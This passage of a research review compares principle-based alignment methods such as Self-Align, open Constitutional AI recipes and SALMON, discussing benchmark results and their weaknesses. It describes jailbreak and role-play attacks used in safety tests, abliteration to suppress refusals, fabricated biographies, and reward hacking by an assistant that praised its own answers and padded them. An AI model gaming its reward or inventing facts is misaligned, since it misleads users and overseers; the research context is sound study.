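| LLaMA-65B | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Alpaca-65B (reproduction) | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Dromedary after engraving | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Dromedary after verbose cloning | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| ChatGPT | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.87 |

The rise in harmlessness from 0.71 to 0.91 is the strongest result in the paper. The test has only about 50 items in each category, so the improvement is roughly ten items, but it is unlikely to be due to chance. The test prompt's wording doesn't explain it either, because LLaMA received the same introductory prompt as Dromedary.

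The Alpaca row is for a 65-billion-parameter version that Sun and colleagues trained themselves, using a similar method but with answers from text-davinci-003. It scored 0.76 on harmlessness, so learning to follow instructions accounts for at most a small part of Dromedary's gain. Most of the gain came from something in Dromedary's own data, but it is unclear whether that was the ethical principle, the style of the worked examples or the choice of requests, since Alpaca's data differed in all of these.

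Honesty barely changed, from 0.72 to 0.74, even though more of the 16 principles concern honesty than harm. The honesty principles require the assistant to admit what it doesn't know, say that it has no real-time information, and acknowledge that its knowledge may be out of date. One possible reason is that harmful requests are usually recognisable from their wording, while admitting ignorance at the right moment also requires an accurate estimate of what the model can answer correctly, which a rule in the prompt can't supply.

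TruthfulQA tests truthfulness with questions that invite common misconceptions. Lin (2022) reported that the best model tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. Sun and colleagues used specially trained models to score whether Dromedary's written answers were true, and whether they were both true and informative.

| Model | Truthful | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|
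| LLaMA-65B | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Alpaca-65B (reproduction) | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Dromedary after engraving | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Dromedary after verbose cloning | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.84 | 0.84 |

After engraving, Dromedary was truthful 17 percentage points more often than LLaMA, but both truthful and informative only four points more often. The other 13 points came from answers that were true but gave the user little information, such as a statement that the assistant can't answer. This fits the principles, under which the assistant should admit when it doesn't know something. Admitting ignorance avoids false claims, so a model that does it more often will look more truthful even if it has gained no new knowledge.

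Vicuna scored 0.84 on both measures with a fifth of Dromedary's parameters. It was trained on conversations with ChatGPT, so it benefited from the human feedback used to train ChatGPT. On this test, imitating ChatGPT worked much better than giving a base model 16 rules.

Sun and colleagues also reported that Dromedary scored 69 on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which they described as a new record, above GPT-4. However, the two models were not scored in the same way. Each question in this version has one correct answer and four or five incorrect ones. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a later post by the benchmark's creators, explains that the original scoring took the answer to which the model gave the highest probability. Sun and colleagues instead showed Dromedary each answer separately, asked whether it was true or false, and ranked the answers by the probability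 of "true". They took the figures for GPT-4 and other competitors from OpenAI. Some of Dromedary's lead may therefore come from how the questions were asked. Dromedary also ranked much lower on written answers, which is a reason to doubt that it was more truthful than GPT-4.

### GPT-4 as judge

Sun and colleagues compared Dromedary with other chatbots on 80 open-ended questions from *Vicuna*, the blog post in which the research group LMSYS introduced its chatbot. They gave GPT-4 two answers to each question in one prompt and used it to rate their helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail and to choose the better one. They did not use GPT-4 to train Dromedary.

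With GPT-4 as the judge, Dromedary ranked above text-davinci-003 and Alpaca but below ChatGPT and Vicuna. Among models built on LLaMA, Dromedary did well in categories that need reasoning, such as mathematics, coding and estimation. It did worse than ChatGPT and Vicuna on writing, roleplay, common sense and general knowledge, where a good answer depends more on organisation.

The published samples show the reasoning advantage and its limits. Given $f(x) = 5x^3 - 2x + 3$ and asked for $f(2)$, Dromedary correctly calculated 39, while Vicuna squared the 2 instead of cubing it and got 19. But when asked for a program that reads a file line by line and counts a specific word, Dromedary wrote one that reads the file word by word and counts how often the word "specific" occurs.

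These rankings are weak evidence. Dromedary's prompt included two sample conversations to improve its answers, one of them taken from Vicuna's own prompt, although the researchers found similar strengths and weaknesses without them. LMSYS has since retired this version of the test. It considers the questions relatively easy and notes that the method does not address position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. Sun and colleagues left human evaluation to future work.

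### The verbose tax

Verbose cloning improved Dromedary's written answers but lowered some of its multiple-choice scores. Sun and colleagues call this loss the "verbose tax", after the "alignment tax", Anthropic's term for abilities a model loses when developers train it to behave well. They don't know the cause and recommend further research.

The measured loss is small. The overall HHH score fell from 0.85 to 0.83, which is about four items out of 200. The harmlessness and honesty scores did not change, and nearly all of the drop came from the "other" category, which fell from 0.88 to 0.81. On TruthfulQA's written-answer task, truthfulness fell by two points, while the share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose by four.

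Longer answers contain more claims that could be wrong, which may explain the small fall in truthfulness. Length can't explain the drop on HHH, where the model only chooses between two finished answers. Harmlessness didn't fall, which suggests that the extra round of copying didn't weaken what the model learned from the principles. With so few items, chance is also a reasonable explanation for the HHH drop.

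The tax may have been avoidable. According to a copy of the developers' notes on Dromedary-2 on the software index Ecosyste.ms, LLaMA-2 with better worked examples gave improved results without verbose cloning, so the developers dropped that stage. The answers in the new examples open and close with general statements and give details in between. This suggests that the first Dromedary's short answers came partly from its examples and the space available for them.

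### Breaking its own principles

Sun and colleagues describe two kinds of failure in the final Dromedary, both on questions that closely resemble those they used to build it.

In one of the five example conversations, the user asks about the weather, and the assistant says that it has no access to weather data and recommends checking a forecast. When the researchers asked the finished Dromedary what the weather was like in New York that day, it gave the city's population and land area instead of admitting that it couldn't answer.

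In another example conversation, the user asks who Zhiqing Sun is, and the assistant says that it lacks information and asks for more context. Asked the same question, the finished Dromedary described Sun as a Chinese-American professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz, born in 1966. Sun is the paper's first author and was at Carnegie Mellon. The researchers class Dromedary's answer as a breach of the candor principle. LLaMA, Alpaca and text-davinci-003 also invented biographies, while Vicuna said it couldn't find a notable person of that name and asked for context.

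Both of Dromedary's bad answers open with "Here is what I know about", a phrase from the worked conversation on the alpaca's family. That conversation demonstrates rule 8, the rule that the assistant should recite related paragraphs when a question concerns something in its knowledge base. Dromedary seems to have recited out of habit when it should have said it didn't know. LLaMA had also used rule 8 often when answering the adversarial questions, so the training data contained many recitations.

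The two rules are compatible in principle, because one applies when the model has information about the subject and the other when it doesn't, but choosing between them requires identifying which case applies. In the worked example, the researchers made that choice themselves when they wrote that Sun was "a normal person". For the generated requests, the choice was left to LLaMA, and a base model that readily invents biographies can't reliably tell which people it has information about. After the researchers removed the thoughts, the trained model no longer stated its choice, so readers couldn't check it.

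Two other samples in the paper have a related weakness. Dromedary uses the form of the worked examples, a disclaimer followed by a numbered list, even though it doesn't suit the question. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, Dromedary says that it can't answer and recommends looking for books on meditation. It doesn't say that the question makes no sense, although one of the principles is to assess whether a question is valid. When asked "Can you trust Asians?", it declines to give a definitive answer and then lists percentages from three named opinion surveys. Text-davinci-003 replies that trust depends on a person's own actions and words, which addresses the prejudice in the question.

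The form also had advantages. When asked why prisons are full of Black and Brown people, an earlier Anthropic model trained on human feedback replied only that it couldn't respond, while Dromedary gave four causes, including the war on drugs and racial bias in the courts. Dromedary also refused to help with thefts and account break-ins that Alpaca explained how to carry out.

Sun and colleagues give no rate for either kind of failure. They say invented facts occur "occasionally" and warn against treating the method as a definitive guardrail.

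### No test of the individual principles

These mixed results make the lack of an ablation a serious gap. An ablation would repeat the whole procedure with one principle removed and compare the resulting model with the original. The most informative version might remove all 16 principles and keep the five conversations, since the answers copied the conversations closely.

The revised version of the paper, which already describes Dromedary-2, still lists this ablation as future work. Dromedary-2 doesn't substitute for it, because its developers changed the base model and the worked examples at the same time. Its better results suggest that the two changes together helped, but they don't show the effect of any single principle. No open replication is known to have run the ablation.

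The conversations might also have brought in outside influences. Dromedary's refusals usually begin "As an AI language model", as do several of the worked answers. Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT's outputs, uses the same words in its reply about the weather. Sun and colleagues used no ChatGPT outputs to teach the rules, but ChatGPT's style was already familiar when they wrote their examples. Five examples were enough to pass on a style to hundreds of thousands of answers.

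### How the starting point differs from Constitutional AI

Both methods fine-tune a base model on answers that a model has written under principles, although Constitutional AI then adds reinforcement learning. In Constitutional AI, the answers came from an assistant that Anthropic had already trained on human feedback to be helpful, and that could follow an instruction to criticise its own reply. LLaMA, which wrote the answers in Self-Align, had no such training. Sun and colleagues could only give it a pattern to continue, so their prompt needed worked conversations as well as rules.

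Anthropic's method also applied a randomly drawn principle to a finished answer, while LLaMA picked its principles before writing. Letting the model pick suits Dromedary's list, because most of its principles apply only to certain requests. A randomly drawn principle about dated knowledge, for example, would be useless for criticising a poem. But if LLaMA picks the wrong principle, or picks the right one and doesn't follow it, no later step checks the answer against a principle, and only a filter for low quality remains.

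Self-Align also changes the usual order of training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and then make it safer. It begins with harmlessness and reliability, and works on fuller, more useful answers in its last stage. Sun and colleagues leave open which order is better. They propose adding Anthropic's self-critique and reinforcement learning to Dromedary, which would give its answers the later check that Self-Align lacks.

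## Critique and revision with open models

By late 2023, several small open models could follow an instruction to criticise their own answers, which the first LLaMA had not been trained to do. Hugging Face's blog post *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (1 February 2024) gives a complete recipe for using these models.

The recipe uses two models from Mistral AI. Mistral-7B-Instruct, already trained as an assistant, writes the answers, critiques and revisions that are used to train Mistral-7B, a base model. Hugging Face chose Mistral-7B-Instruct because it followed instructions well and had few guardrails. A model that already refused every bad request would give no bad answers to criticise.

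### One exchange, two training examples

The requests came from a dataset Anthropic had released, in which people tried to provoke a model into bad answers. Hugging Face gives the example of a request for advice on stealing an iPhone from an Apple store. Mistral-7B-Instruct replies with a numbered plan that begins with choosing which phone to take. The model then receives the first half of a principle from Anthropic's constitution, an instruction to consider whether the request drew out anything illegal or dangerous and to discuss a better response. After writing this critique, the model receives the second half, an instruction to rewrite its answer. In the new answer, it explains that such a theft is unethical and illegal.

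If $x$ is the request and $c_{\text{crit}}$ and $c_{\text{rev}}$ are the two halves of the principle, the assistant produces a first answer $y_0$, a critique $k$ and a revision $y_1$:

$$y_0 \sim p_{\text{inst}}(\cdot \mid x), \qquad k \sim p_{\text{inst}}(\cdot \mid x, y_0, c_{\text{crit}}), \qquad y_1 \sim p_{\text{inst}}(\cdot \mid x, y_0, c_{\text{crit}}, k, c_{\text{rev}})$$

Each such exchange can supply either of two training examples. Fine-tuning trains the base model to answer $x$ with the revised answer, $y_1$. For DPO, $y_1$ is the preferred answer and the original, $y_0$, is the rejected one. Both examples leave out the principle and the critique, so the rules are not in the prompts used for training, as in Self-Align. The dataset had about 42,600 training requests, and Hugging Face used half for fine-tuning and half for DPO.

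This skips the step in Anthropic's method where a model compared two answers under a principle. The revision is instead always labelled as the better answer, so the label is wrong whenever the revision is no better than the original. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) expresses the requirement that the revision $y_1$ be better than the original $y_0$ as $R(y_1) > R(y_0)$, where $R$ measures how well an answer is aligned.

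The requirement can fail in two ways. The model may overlook the fault in its answer. Hugging Face shows a case of this but doesn't report how often it happened. The principle may also not suit the request. If the program draws a principle about sexism for the iPhone request, the model can follow it and still return a plan for theft, which would then serve as an example of a good answer in fine-tuning.

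Developers still use this pairing. *Thomson* (2026), which describes training on a document called the Public AI Constitution, also takes the revision as the preferred answer and the original as the rejected one. For pairs from human experts, it adds the missing check by first comparing each revision with the constitution.

### The example dialogues

Hugging Face took its constitution directly from Anthropic but found that it was not enough by itself. Mistral-7B-Instruct often began its revisions with phrases such as "sure, here is a revised response". A base model trained on these would learn to use such phrases even when the user had not asked for a revision. The researchers therefore placed example dialogues before each exchange to show the right form. They generated new examples instead of using Anthropic's because the underlying models were so different.

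In one of these dialogues, a user asks for pranks to play on a boss. The first answer lists ten, several of which involve fake emails or accounts in the boss's name. The critique describes the stress and damage these pranks could cause. The instruction for the revision is to remove all harmful content and politely point out any harmful assumptions. A list of harmless pranks would have satisfied that instruction, but the revision only warns about the harm pranks can do.

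The dialogue therefore teaches a particular way of refusing that the principle does not require. Dromedary's five worked conversations had a similar effect, and in both projects a developer who edited only the principles would have left part of the standard unchanged. *Multilingual Constitutional AI* (Bevan, 2024) translated the critique-and-revision dialogues into each of the eight languages its model was to cover. They did not fully solve the original problem there, since some revisions still came with unwanted commentary.

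### Ten requests

Hugging Face fine-tuned Mistral-7B on the revisions and UltraChat, a dataset of ordinary helpful conversations, and then applied DPO. To test safety, the researchers gave each model ten requests from the held-out part of the dataset, such as how to steal a neighbour's pet or tarnish somebody's reputation. They repeated the test with a safety instruction in the prompt, with a well-known jailbreak that tells the model to play a character without restrictions, and with both. The table shows how many of the ten answers avoided undesirable content.

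| Model | Request alone | Safety instruction | Jailbreak | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, fine-tuning and DPO | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Constitutional data, fine-tuning only | 10 | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| Constitutional data, fine-tuning and DPO | 10 | 10 | 5 | 7 |

Ten requests are very few. Every model received the same ones, so the answers were not independent and a paired test suits the data better than Fisher's exact test. A paired test counts only the requests on which two models differed. Without the jailbreak there were five, all in favour of the constitutional model. Five coin tosses all land the same way one time in 16, so the p-value for the difference between 10 and 5 is about 0.06. For the difference between 5 and 1 under the jailbreak, it is at least 0.125. Fisher's test, which assumes independent answers, would give about 0.03 and 0.14.

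A perfect score also doesn't rule out frequent failures, since a model that mishandled a quarter of such requests would still pass all ten about 6% of the time. The researchers call the test a "vibes based evaluation". It also lacked harmless requests that sound harmful, so a model would have lost no marks for refusing too readily.

The safety instruction didn't help the baseline, which went from 5 to 4. This could suggest that a rule has more effect in training than in the prompt, but the instruction was missing a few words, and prompting worked better in other experiments.

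DPO did not change any of the four counts. It could not raise those in the first two columns because fine-tuning had already brought them to the maximum of ten. *Mistral 7B Constitutional AI*, the model card for the DPO version, reports three training passes over a mixture of constitutional pairs and UltraFeedback pairs. On held-out pairs, the loss began near 0.69, the value for a model with no preference, and fell to about 0.50 after one pass. It then rose to 0.63 as the model memorised its training pairs, on which the loss dropped to a few hundredths.

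At the end of training, the model ranked 67% of the held-out pairs correctly, no better than it had less than a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. It had also become much less likely than before training to write either answer in a typical pair, including the preferred one. DPO allows this because its loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' likelihoods. The model card doesn't report results for the constitutional pairs separately from the UltraFeedback ones, so the 67% doesn't measure how well the model learned the constitution's preferences.

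### Inherited helpfulness

Hugging Face measured helpfulness with MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions whose answers GPT-4 scores from 1 to 10. Adding 15% of the constitutional data to UltraChat raised the fine-tuned model's score from about 6.25 to about 6.38, and larger shares raised it further. (The post gives this 15% as 32,000 examples, but 15% of the 21,300 fine-tuning examples is about 3,200.) After DPO, the scores varied more but did not clearly fall.

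The gain is surprising at first because the added examples mostly teach a model to refuse requests. The researchers suggest that the new model probably inherited some of its helpfulness from Mistral-7B-Instruct, a strong assistant, which would make the recipe partly distillation.

The same caveat applies to safety. The principle is to remove harmful content, but what counts as harmful depends on how Mistral-7B-Instruct's developers trained it. A useful control would be to train the base model on the same number of ordinary answers from Mistral-7B-Instruct, without critique or revision. If MT-Bench scores rose equally, the gain could not be attributed to the constitution. If the model also became safer, some of that improvement would have come from Mistral-7B-Instruct.

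### Sarcasm by editing two principles

Hugging Face also tried to make the model refuse in the style of xAI's assistant Grok. The researchers rewrote the revision instructions in two of Anthropic's principles and kept the serious tone of the critique instructions. The first revision instruction was originally to remove insensitive, sexist, racist or socially inappropriate content, and the new one is to "sarcastically call out" such content. Under the second, which concerns criminal plans, the model has to reject the request "with a bit of humor".

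The revisions changed accordingly. When asked how to embezzle money, the assistant tells the user to pump the brakes before a joyride to "Embezzlementville". The model card for Hugging Face's *Mistral 7B Grok* lists the same base model as before, Mistral-7B, so the style does not come from a different base model.

This is better evidence than Dromedary offers that editing the text changes the result, since both versions used the same pipeline. But the researchers also replaced the example dialogues, and the new ones may have contributed as much to the style as the two edited instructions. In one, a user complains about poor people on welfare, and the revision begins with "Oh honey" and calls such judgements lazy thinking. The researchers also give samples but don't report how often the trained model was sarcastic.

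Some samples show how the edit changed the substance of answers. One user wrote only "Hispanic Word of the Day", and the reply mocked the user even though the message was not offensive. The instruction presupposes that the answer contains something to call out, but in this case there was nothing. Another user asked whether morning or night was better for robbing a convenience store. The reply jokes about the user's intelligence, recommends night because fewer people are around, and then advises against the crime. It satisfies the request for humour but not the instruction to reject the plan. Hugging Face found this reply in the dataset meant for training.

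Even so, the sarcastic model did at least as well as the ordinary constitutional model on the ten requests. After DPO, it avoided undesirable content nine times under the jailbreak, compared with five for the ordinary model, though with so few requests the difference could easily be chance. The DPO version had learned to answer both sarcastically and plainly, probably because the UltraFeedback pairs contained ordinary answers. The researchers found it "a bit too over-trained and snarky" and recommended the version trained only with fine-tuning.

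### Filtering the revisions

*Distilled Self-Critique of LLMs with Synthetic Data* (Gallego, December 2023) predates the recipe by two months and addresses its main weakness, which is that revisions go unchecked. Gallego used Stable Beluga, an open assistant with versions of 7 and 13 billion parameters. The model answered 478 harmful requests and revised each answer once. For the revisions, Gallego used one fixed principle instead of a list, telling the model to identify ways in which its last response was harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous or illegal, and then to rewrite the response without them. GPT-3.5 judged whether each revision was safe enough to keep, and Gallego fine-tuned the model on those that passed.

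He presents the procedure as Bayesian inference. The model's own distribution over answers acts as the prior, and a reward $r$ acts as the evidence. The program keeps a revision $y'$ of an earlier answer $y$ with probability

$$\min\left(1, \frac{e^{r(y')}}{e^{r(y)}}\right)$$

so it always keeps an improvement and sometimes keeps a change for the worse. In the safety experiment, GPT-3.5's verdict set $e^{r}$ to 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one. In effect, the formula becomes a filter that rejects unsafe revisions.

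The table shows how often GPT-3.5 classified answers to new harmful requests as safe. Gallego trained Phi-1.5, a Microsoft model with 1.3 billion parameters, on Stable Beluga 7B's revisions.

| Method | Stable Beluga 7B | Stable Beluga 13B | Phi-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Safety instruction in the prompt | 0.70 | 0.67 | not tested |
| Critique and revision while answering | 0.72 | 0.70 | not tested |
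| Fine-tuning without the filter | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Fine-tuning with the filter | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

Without the filter, training on revisions was no better than putting a safety instruction in the prompt. The filter accounts for the rest of the gain, which is partly circular because GPT-3.5 both selected the training answers and graded the test. The filter also added a second written standard, since GPT-3.5's instructions mention bias, profanity, cruelty and "anything disturbing", a somewhat different list from the one in the principle.

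After training, Stable Beluga 13B can answer a user with something like a reviewer's notes on a better answer, an oddity that the scores don't reflect. When a user asks how to commit insurance fraud, it replies with a numbered list, one item of which advises against "encouraging the user to plan a fake accident". Bai and colleagues had found at Anthropic that a model sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision, or the reverse. In Gallego's experiment, training seems to have carried the same confusion into the finished assistant.

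Writing usable revisions takes a capable model, but the Phi-1.5 column shows that a much smaller model can learn from them.

### Model collapse in Llama 3-8B

The clearest failure occurred when one small model both criticised and revised its own answers. In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) first fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3-8B on general instructions with answers from GPT-4. The model then answered Anthropic's red-team requests, and criticised and revised its answers under randomly drawn principles. This produced 11,000 exchanges, of which 10,000 were used for fine-tuning. For the preference stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each request, and GPT-4o chose the less harmful one under a principle. About 5,000 of these pairs were used for DPO. This preference stage is closer to Anthropic's procedure than the Hugging Face recipe is.

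The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 71% to 42%. The MT-Bench score also fell, from 6.05 to 5.46, mostly because the score on the second part of each question dropped from 5.28 to 4.28. Zhang attributes the loss to the usual trade-off, in which a safer model declines more requests. That explanation is unlikely because MT-Bench consists of ordinary tasks such as writing, mathematics and coding.

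A better candidate is the fault named in the paper's title. The trained model sometimes finished an answer and then kept repeating that the user should have a great day and ask any further questions. Zhang calls this "model collapse", a term researchers use for the decay of models trained on model-written text. If the first answer ended in such a loop, the repeated text would still be in the model's context when it answered the second part.

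Zhang traced the repetition to the revisions. Many of them contained strings of repeated emojis, and the model seems to have learned to repeat itself in general. Zhang argues that an 8-billion-parameter model can't tell noise from content as well as Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model could, and suggests that self-improvement emerges only in larger models. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* puts a threshold at about 50 billion parameters, below which revision often makes an answer less coherent.

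The evidence for such a threshold is thin. Zhang did not train a larger model on the same faulty revisions, so the experiment can't show that size would have prevented the collapse. Hugging Face reported no collapse in a model of seven billion parameters, and Phi-1.5 improved with far fewer. Two other differences may matter more than size. Hugging Face's example dialogues showed what a clean revision looks like, and its fine-tuning mixed the revisions with all of UltraChat, so the base model was also trained on many answers that ended normally. Zhang used only the revisions in that stage.

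Zhang had proposed cleaning the revisions with a stronger model, and a later Stanford course project, also under the name Zhang, tried it. *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering* used GPT-4o-mini to remove emojis, repeated sentences and broken endings from about 22,000 responses. GPT-4o-mini was told not to make any response more or less willing to help, since that would have altered the preference labels. The project applied the cleaning before fine-tuning and again to the answers before GPT-4o compared them.

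Training then ran smoothly, and the model came to rank about 68% of pairs correctly. Zhang says the run avoided collapse, but the evidence is training curves that resemble the healthy part of the original run. Collapse shows up in what a model writes, and the project reported no results for the measures of repetition, safety and helpfulness it had prepared. Cleaning probably solves the problem, but this has not been proven.

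### What the starting model must be able to do

The model that writes the revisions has to give harmful answers and then recognise them as harmful, and these demands conflict. Without harmful answers, the pairs will contain no contrast. Most open assistants released after 2023 had safety training and refused too often to supply the harmful answers. Some researchers therefore use "abliteration", which suppresses refusals by removing a single direction from a model's internal activations.

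Chacón Menke and Tan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, abliterated four assistants (modified them to suppress refusals) of between 7 and 9 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and a version of Llama trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. For each of 90 harmful requests, each model wrote an answer, criticised it under a set of rules, and rewrote it. They did not train the models on the rewritten answers, so the experiment tests only the first half of the recipe, critique and revision.

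Models of nearly the same size behaved very differently. The two based on Llama produced far fewer harmful answers after revision, and the reasoning version produced none in several categories. Gemma and Qwen improved little, mostly because their critiques did not identify the harm. Some critiques even suggested ways to make a harmful answer more effective. Llama 3.1 often identified the problem but added a warning instead of removing the harmful content.

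Abliteration may explain part of this. On a test that asks whether everyday actions are wrong, Qwen's score fell from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to guessing, while the Llama models lost less than one point. After abliteration, Qwen almost always answered "no" when asked whether something was wrong. It could still pick out harmful situations in a multiple-choice test, so it had kept much of the knowledge but could no longer apply it in an open question. General ability did not predict success at revising either. The reasoning version of Llama was the best at revising, although its 56% on a broad test of knowledge was the lowest score of the four models.

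A much larger model can also fail at critique. *Self-Directed Synthetic Dialogues and Revisions* (2024) used three strong open models, one with 70 billion parameters, to write conversations and revise the turns that violated a principle. The models could not produce stable critiques of their own conversations, so GPT-4 wrote the critiques instead.

Bai and colleagues tested whether the critique was needed by asking models for a revision directly. They found that the critique improved harmlessness in small models but made no noticeable difference in large ones. Bevan got the opposite result with Mistral NeMo, a model of 12 billion parameters. He used about 7,000 red-team requests in eight languages, each labeled with the kinds of harm it involves, and inserted those labels into Anthropic's principles. This matched a request about violence with a principle about violence, whereas drawing principles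 at random can pair a request with an irrelevant one. He generated the data with an abliterated NeMo and trained the NeMo base model on a mixture of that data and translated UltraFeedback examples, which made up 85% of the total.

GPT-4o judged answers to 600 held-out requests and rated 31% harmful for a baseline trained without the constitutional data, 25% for the model trained on critique and revision, 14% for the model trained on revision alone, and 25% for Mistral's own safety-trained assistant. Using 600 requests makes these differences much more reliable than those in Hugging Face's test, but Bevan trained each model only once and didn't test helpfulness.

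He tentatively attributes the result to data quality. Unwanted commentary was much more common in revisions that followed a critique, for reasons he couldn't identify. The original answers were also a problem. The abliterated model gave harmful answers to only 45% of the test requests, which suggests that many training pairs contrasted two harmless answers. The result therefore reflects these revisions more than critique in general. It does show that the written principle can influence the model through the revision instruction alone.

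### Forty-two pairs

*Constitutional AI from Base Models*, a blog post about an individual experiment, does without a finished assistant. Its developer started with Llama-3.2-3B, a base model with three billion parameters, and used six human-written examples to teach it the form of an answer. The model then answered requests and revised each answer four times under a list of 18 principles. The revisions served as the preferred answers for DPO.

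Even this base model refused blunt requests, such as one for bomb-making instructions, so the test used 24 requests disguised as role-play, hypothetical questions or injected instructions. The developer repeated the training with ten random seeds. Before DPO, 213 of 240 attacks succeeded (88.75%), and afterwards 211 did (87.92%).

The post attributes the result to too little data, since DPO had only 42 pairs. The training record supports this. The model learned to rank between 80% and 100% of the pairs correctly, but the preference didn't carry over to new requests. An earlier run, made before the developer had fixed several bugs, showed an average improvement of about 50%, but individual seeds ranged from 4% to 71%, so testing only one seed could have made the method look successful.

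Other projects suggest how much data is enough. Gallego changed his models' behaviour with revisions of at most 478 answers, though he used fine-tuning rather than DPO. Bevan's mixture included about 3,000 constitutional examples for fine-tuning and about 1,200 pairs for DPO. Too little data may not have been the only problem in the 42-pair experiment. A base model that had seen six examples of a good answer wrote its own critiques and revisions, and they were probably poor. Phi-1.5, at less than half that model's size, learned well from revisions written by a 7-billion-parameter assistant.

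The developer had also expected a model trained this way to adapt to different writing styles more easily than an ordinary assistant, but it scored 2.28 out of 5 for following a requested style, while an instruction-tuned model scored 5.0. *Constitutional AI from Base Models* attributes the low score to the principles, which push answers towards one safe pattern. The six examples are a simpler explanation, because a model with so little practice in following instructions would struggle to follow one about style whatever its constitution contained.

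## A reward model that reads the principles (SALMON)

SALMON's reward model receives the principles together with every answer it scores, whereas Constitutional AI and Self-Align use the principles only to produce the training data.

Sun and colleagues call such a model "instructable". They wanted one so that they could counter reward hacking by describing the assistant's unwanted behavior in words. The usual remedy is to collect fresh human comparisons of the assistant's latest answers, as Meta did weekly, over five rounds, for LLaMA-2-Chat.

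### From principles to labels

The researchers first fine-tuned the base model LLaMA-2-70B with an improved version of Self-Align, which had six worked conversations instead of five and a seventeenth rule about answering in the user's language. The 150,000 requests came from existing collections. About 90,000 of them were from conversations with ChatGPT that users had shared, and the researchers left out ChatGPT's answers.

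The fine-tuned model then wrote two answers to each of about 9,800 requests from OpenAssistant, a dataset written by volunteers, and judged those answers itself. The judge prompt contained one principle and asked whether answer (A) or (B) was better. The researchers took the difference between the log-probabilities of the two letters as a measure of how strongly the model favoured one answer. They then swapped the answers and averaged the two results to reduce position bias. The averaged gap in favour of answer 1 under principle $p$ is

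$$g_p = \frac{1}{2}\left[\log\frac{P(\text{A})}{P(\text{B})}\bigg|_{\text{answer 1 is A}} + \;\log\frac{P(\text{B})}{P(\text{A})}\bigg|_{\text{answer 1 is B}}\right]$$

A gap of 2 means that the model favours answer 1 by odds of about seven to one.

The labelling list had ten principles, such as being concise, ethical, creative and comprehensive. Anthropic's method needed to start with an assistant that human feedback had already made helpful. Sun and colleagues didn't need one because their list covered helpfulness and honesty as well as harm.

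To build a training example, a program drew some of the ten principles at random and replaced some of those with their negative versions. For each negated principle, it reversed the sign of the gap. The label came from the principle with the largest gap in either direction. All the principles drawn went into the reward model's prompt.

The numbers in the following example are invented. A user asks why bread rises. One answer is two sentences long, and the other runs to five paragraphs and includes a history of yeast. The program draws three principles and negates the one about fluency. A positive number means the short answer is preferred.

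| Principle | Short answer shown first | Long answer shown first | Average | Gap used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 2.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Comprehensive | −0.9 | −1.7 | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| Natural and fluent (negated) | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.9 |

The short answer wins because the concise principle has the largest gap, even though the other two principles favour the long answer and the three gaps add up to −0.2. If the program had negated the concise principle instead of the one about fluency, the long answer would have won. Changing the text of the principles can reverse the label, so a reward model that ignored them would often be wrong. Training therefore pushes the model to use them.

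In SALMON's worked example, all three principles favour the same answer, so this kind of conflict doesn't arise. According to the reward model's prompt, a good response should meet all of the listed criteria, but the label reflects only the criterion with the largest gap. When the principles favour different answers, the reward model therefore learns something different from what its prompt describes.

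In the same worked example, the negated principle is the ethical one, so under it the AI should avoid content that is free from offensive or harmful material. The reward model therefore learns to score the less ethical answer higher when given a negated principle like this. It has to do this to follow arbitrary principles, but a badly written principle could then lead it to reward harmful answers.

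### Correcting reward hacking with a sentence

For reinforcement learning, Sun and colleagues used a different list of 14 principles. Five repeat labelling principles word for word. Others are new, including ones about protecting privacy, handling numbers correctly and explaining why a question makes no sense. Three principles were drawn for each request. With equal chances, each would have applied to about a fifth of the requests, so the assistant was rewarded for protecting privacy on some requests and not on others. The researchers favoured the ethical principle for requests meant to provoke harm and a principle about consistent reasoning for reasoning problems.

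In preliminary experiments, the assistant showed three habits that could raise its score without improving its answers. It often gave general advice when the user needed a concrete solution. It praised its own answers. It also added teaching the user hadn't asked for, such as a similar problem after solving the one in the request.

The researchers wrote a principle against each habit and added it to the reward model's prompt alongside the ones drawn at random. The principle against self-praise tells the AI to avoid commenting on its own response. The researchers didn't retrain the reward model or collect new comparisons.

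The habit of teaching too much may have come partly from the principles. Under one, answers should educate the user, and under another, they should give extensive detail when the user wants information. An assistant that adds a second worked problem is arguably following both. If so, the added principle repaired a fault in the reward model and also set a limit that the original list lacked.

Sun and colleagues report that all three additions worked well, but they measured the effect on the reward model only for self-praise. They used pairs of answers from Anthropic in which people had marked the more helpful one. For a harder version of the test, they added a passage saying the response engages perfectly with the instruction and is helpful, accurate and safe. They evidently added it to the worse answer in each pair, since several judges scored far below the 50% expected from guessing. The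 table shows how often each judge picked the better answer.

| Judge | Helpfulness pairs | Harmlessness pairs | Helpfulness pairs with self-praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model before training on principles | 71.8% | 70.3% | 56.3% |
| SALMON with helpfulness principles | 72.1% | 64.1% | 17.3% |
| SALMON with harmlessness principles | 59.2% | 71.2% | 15.0% |
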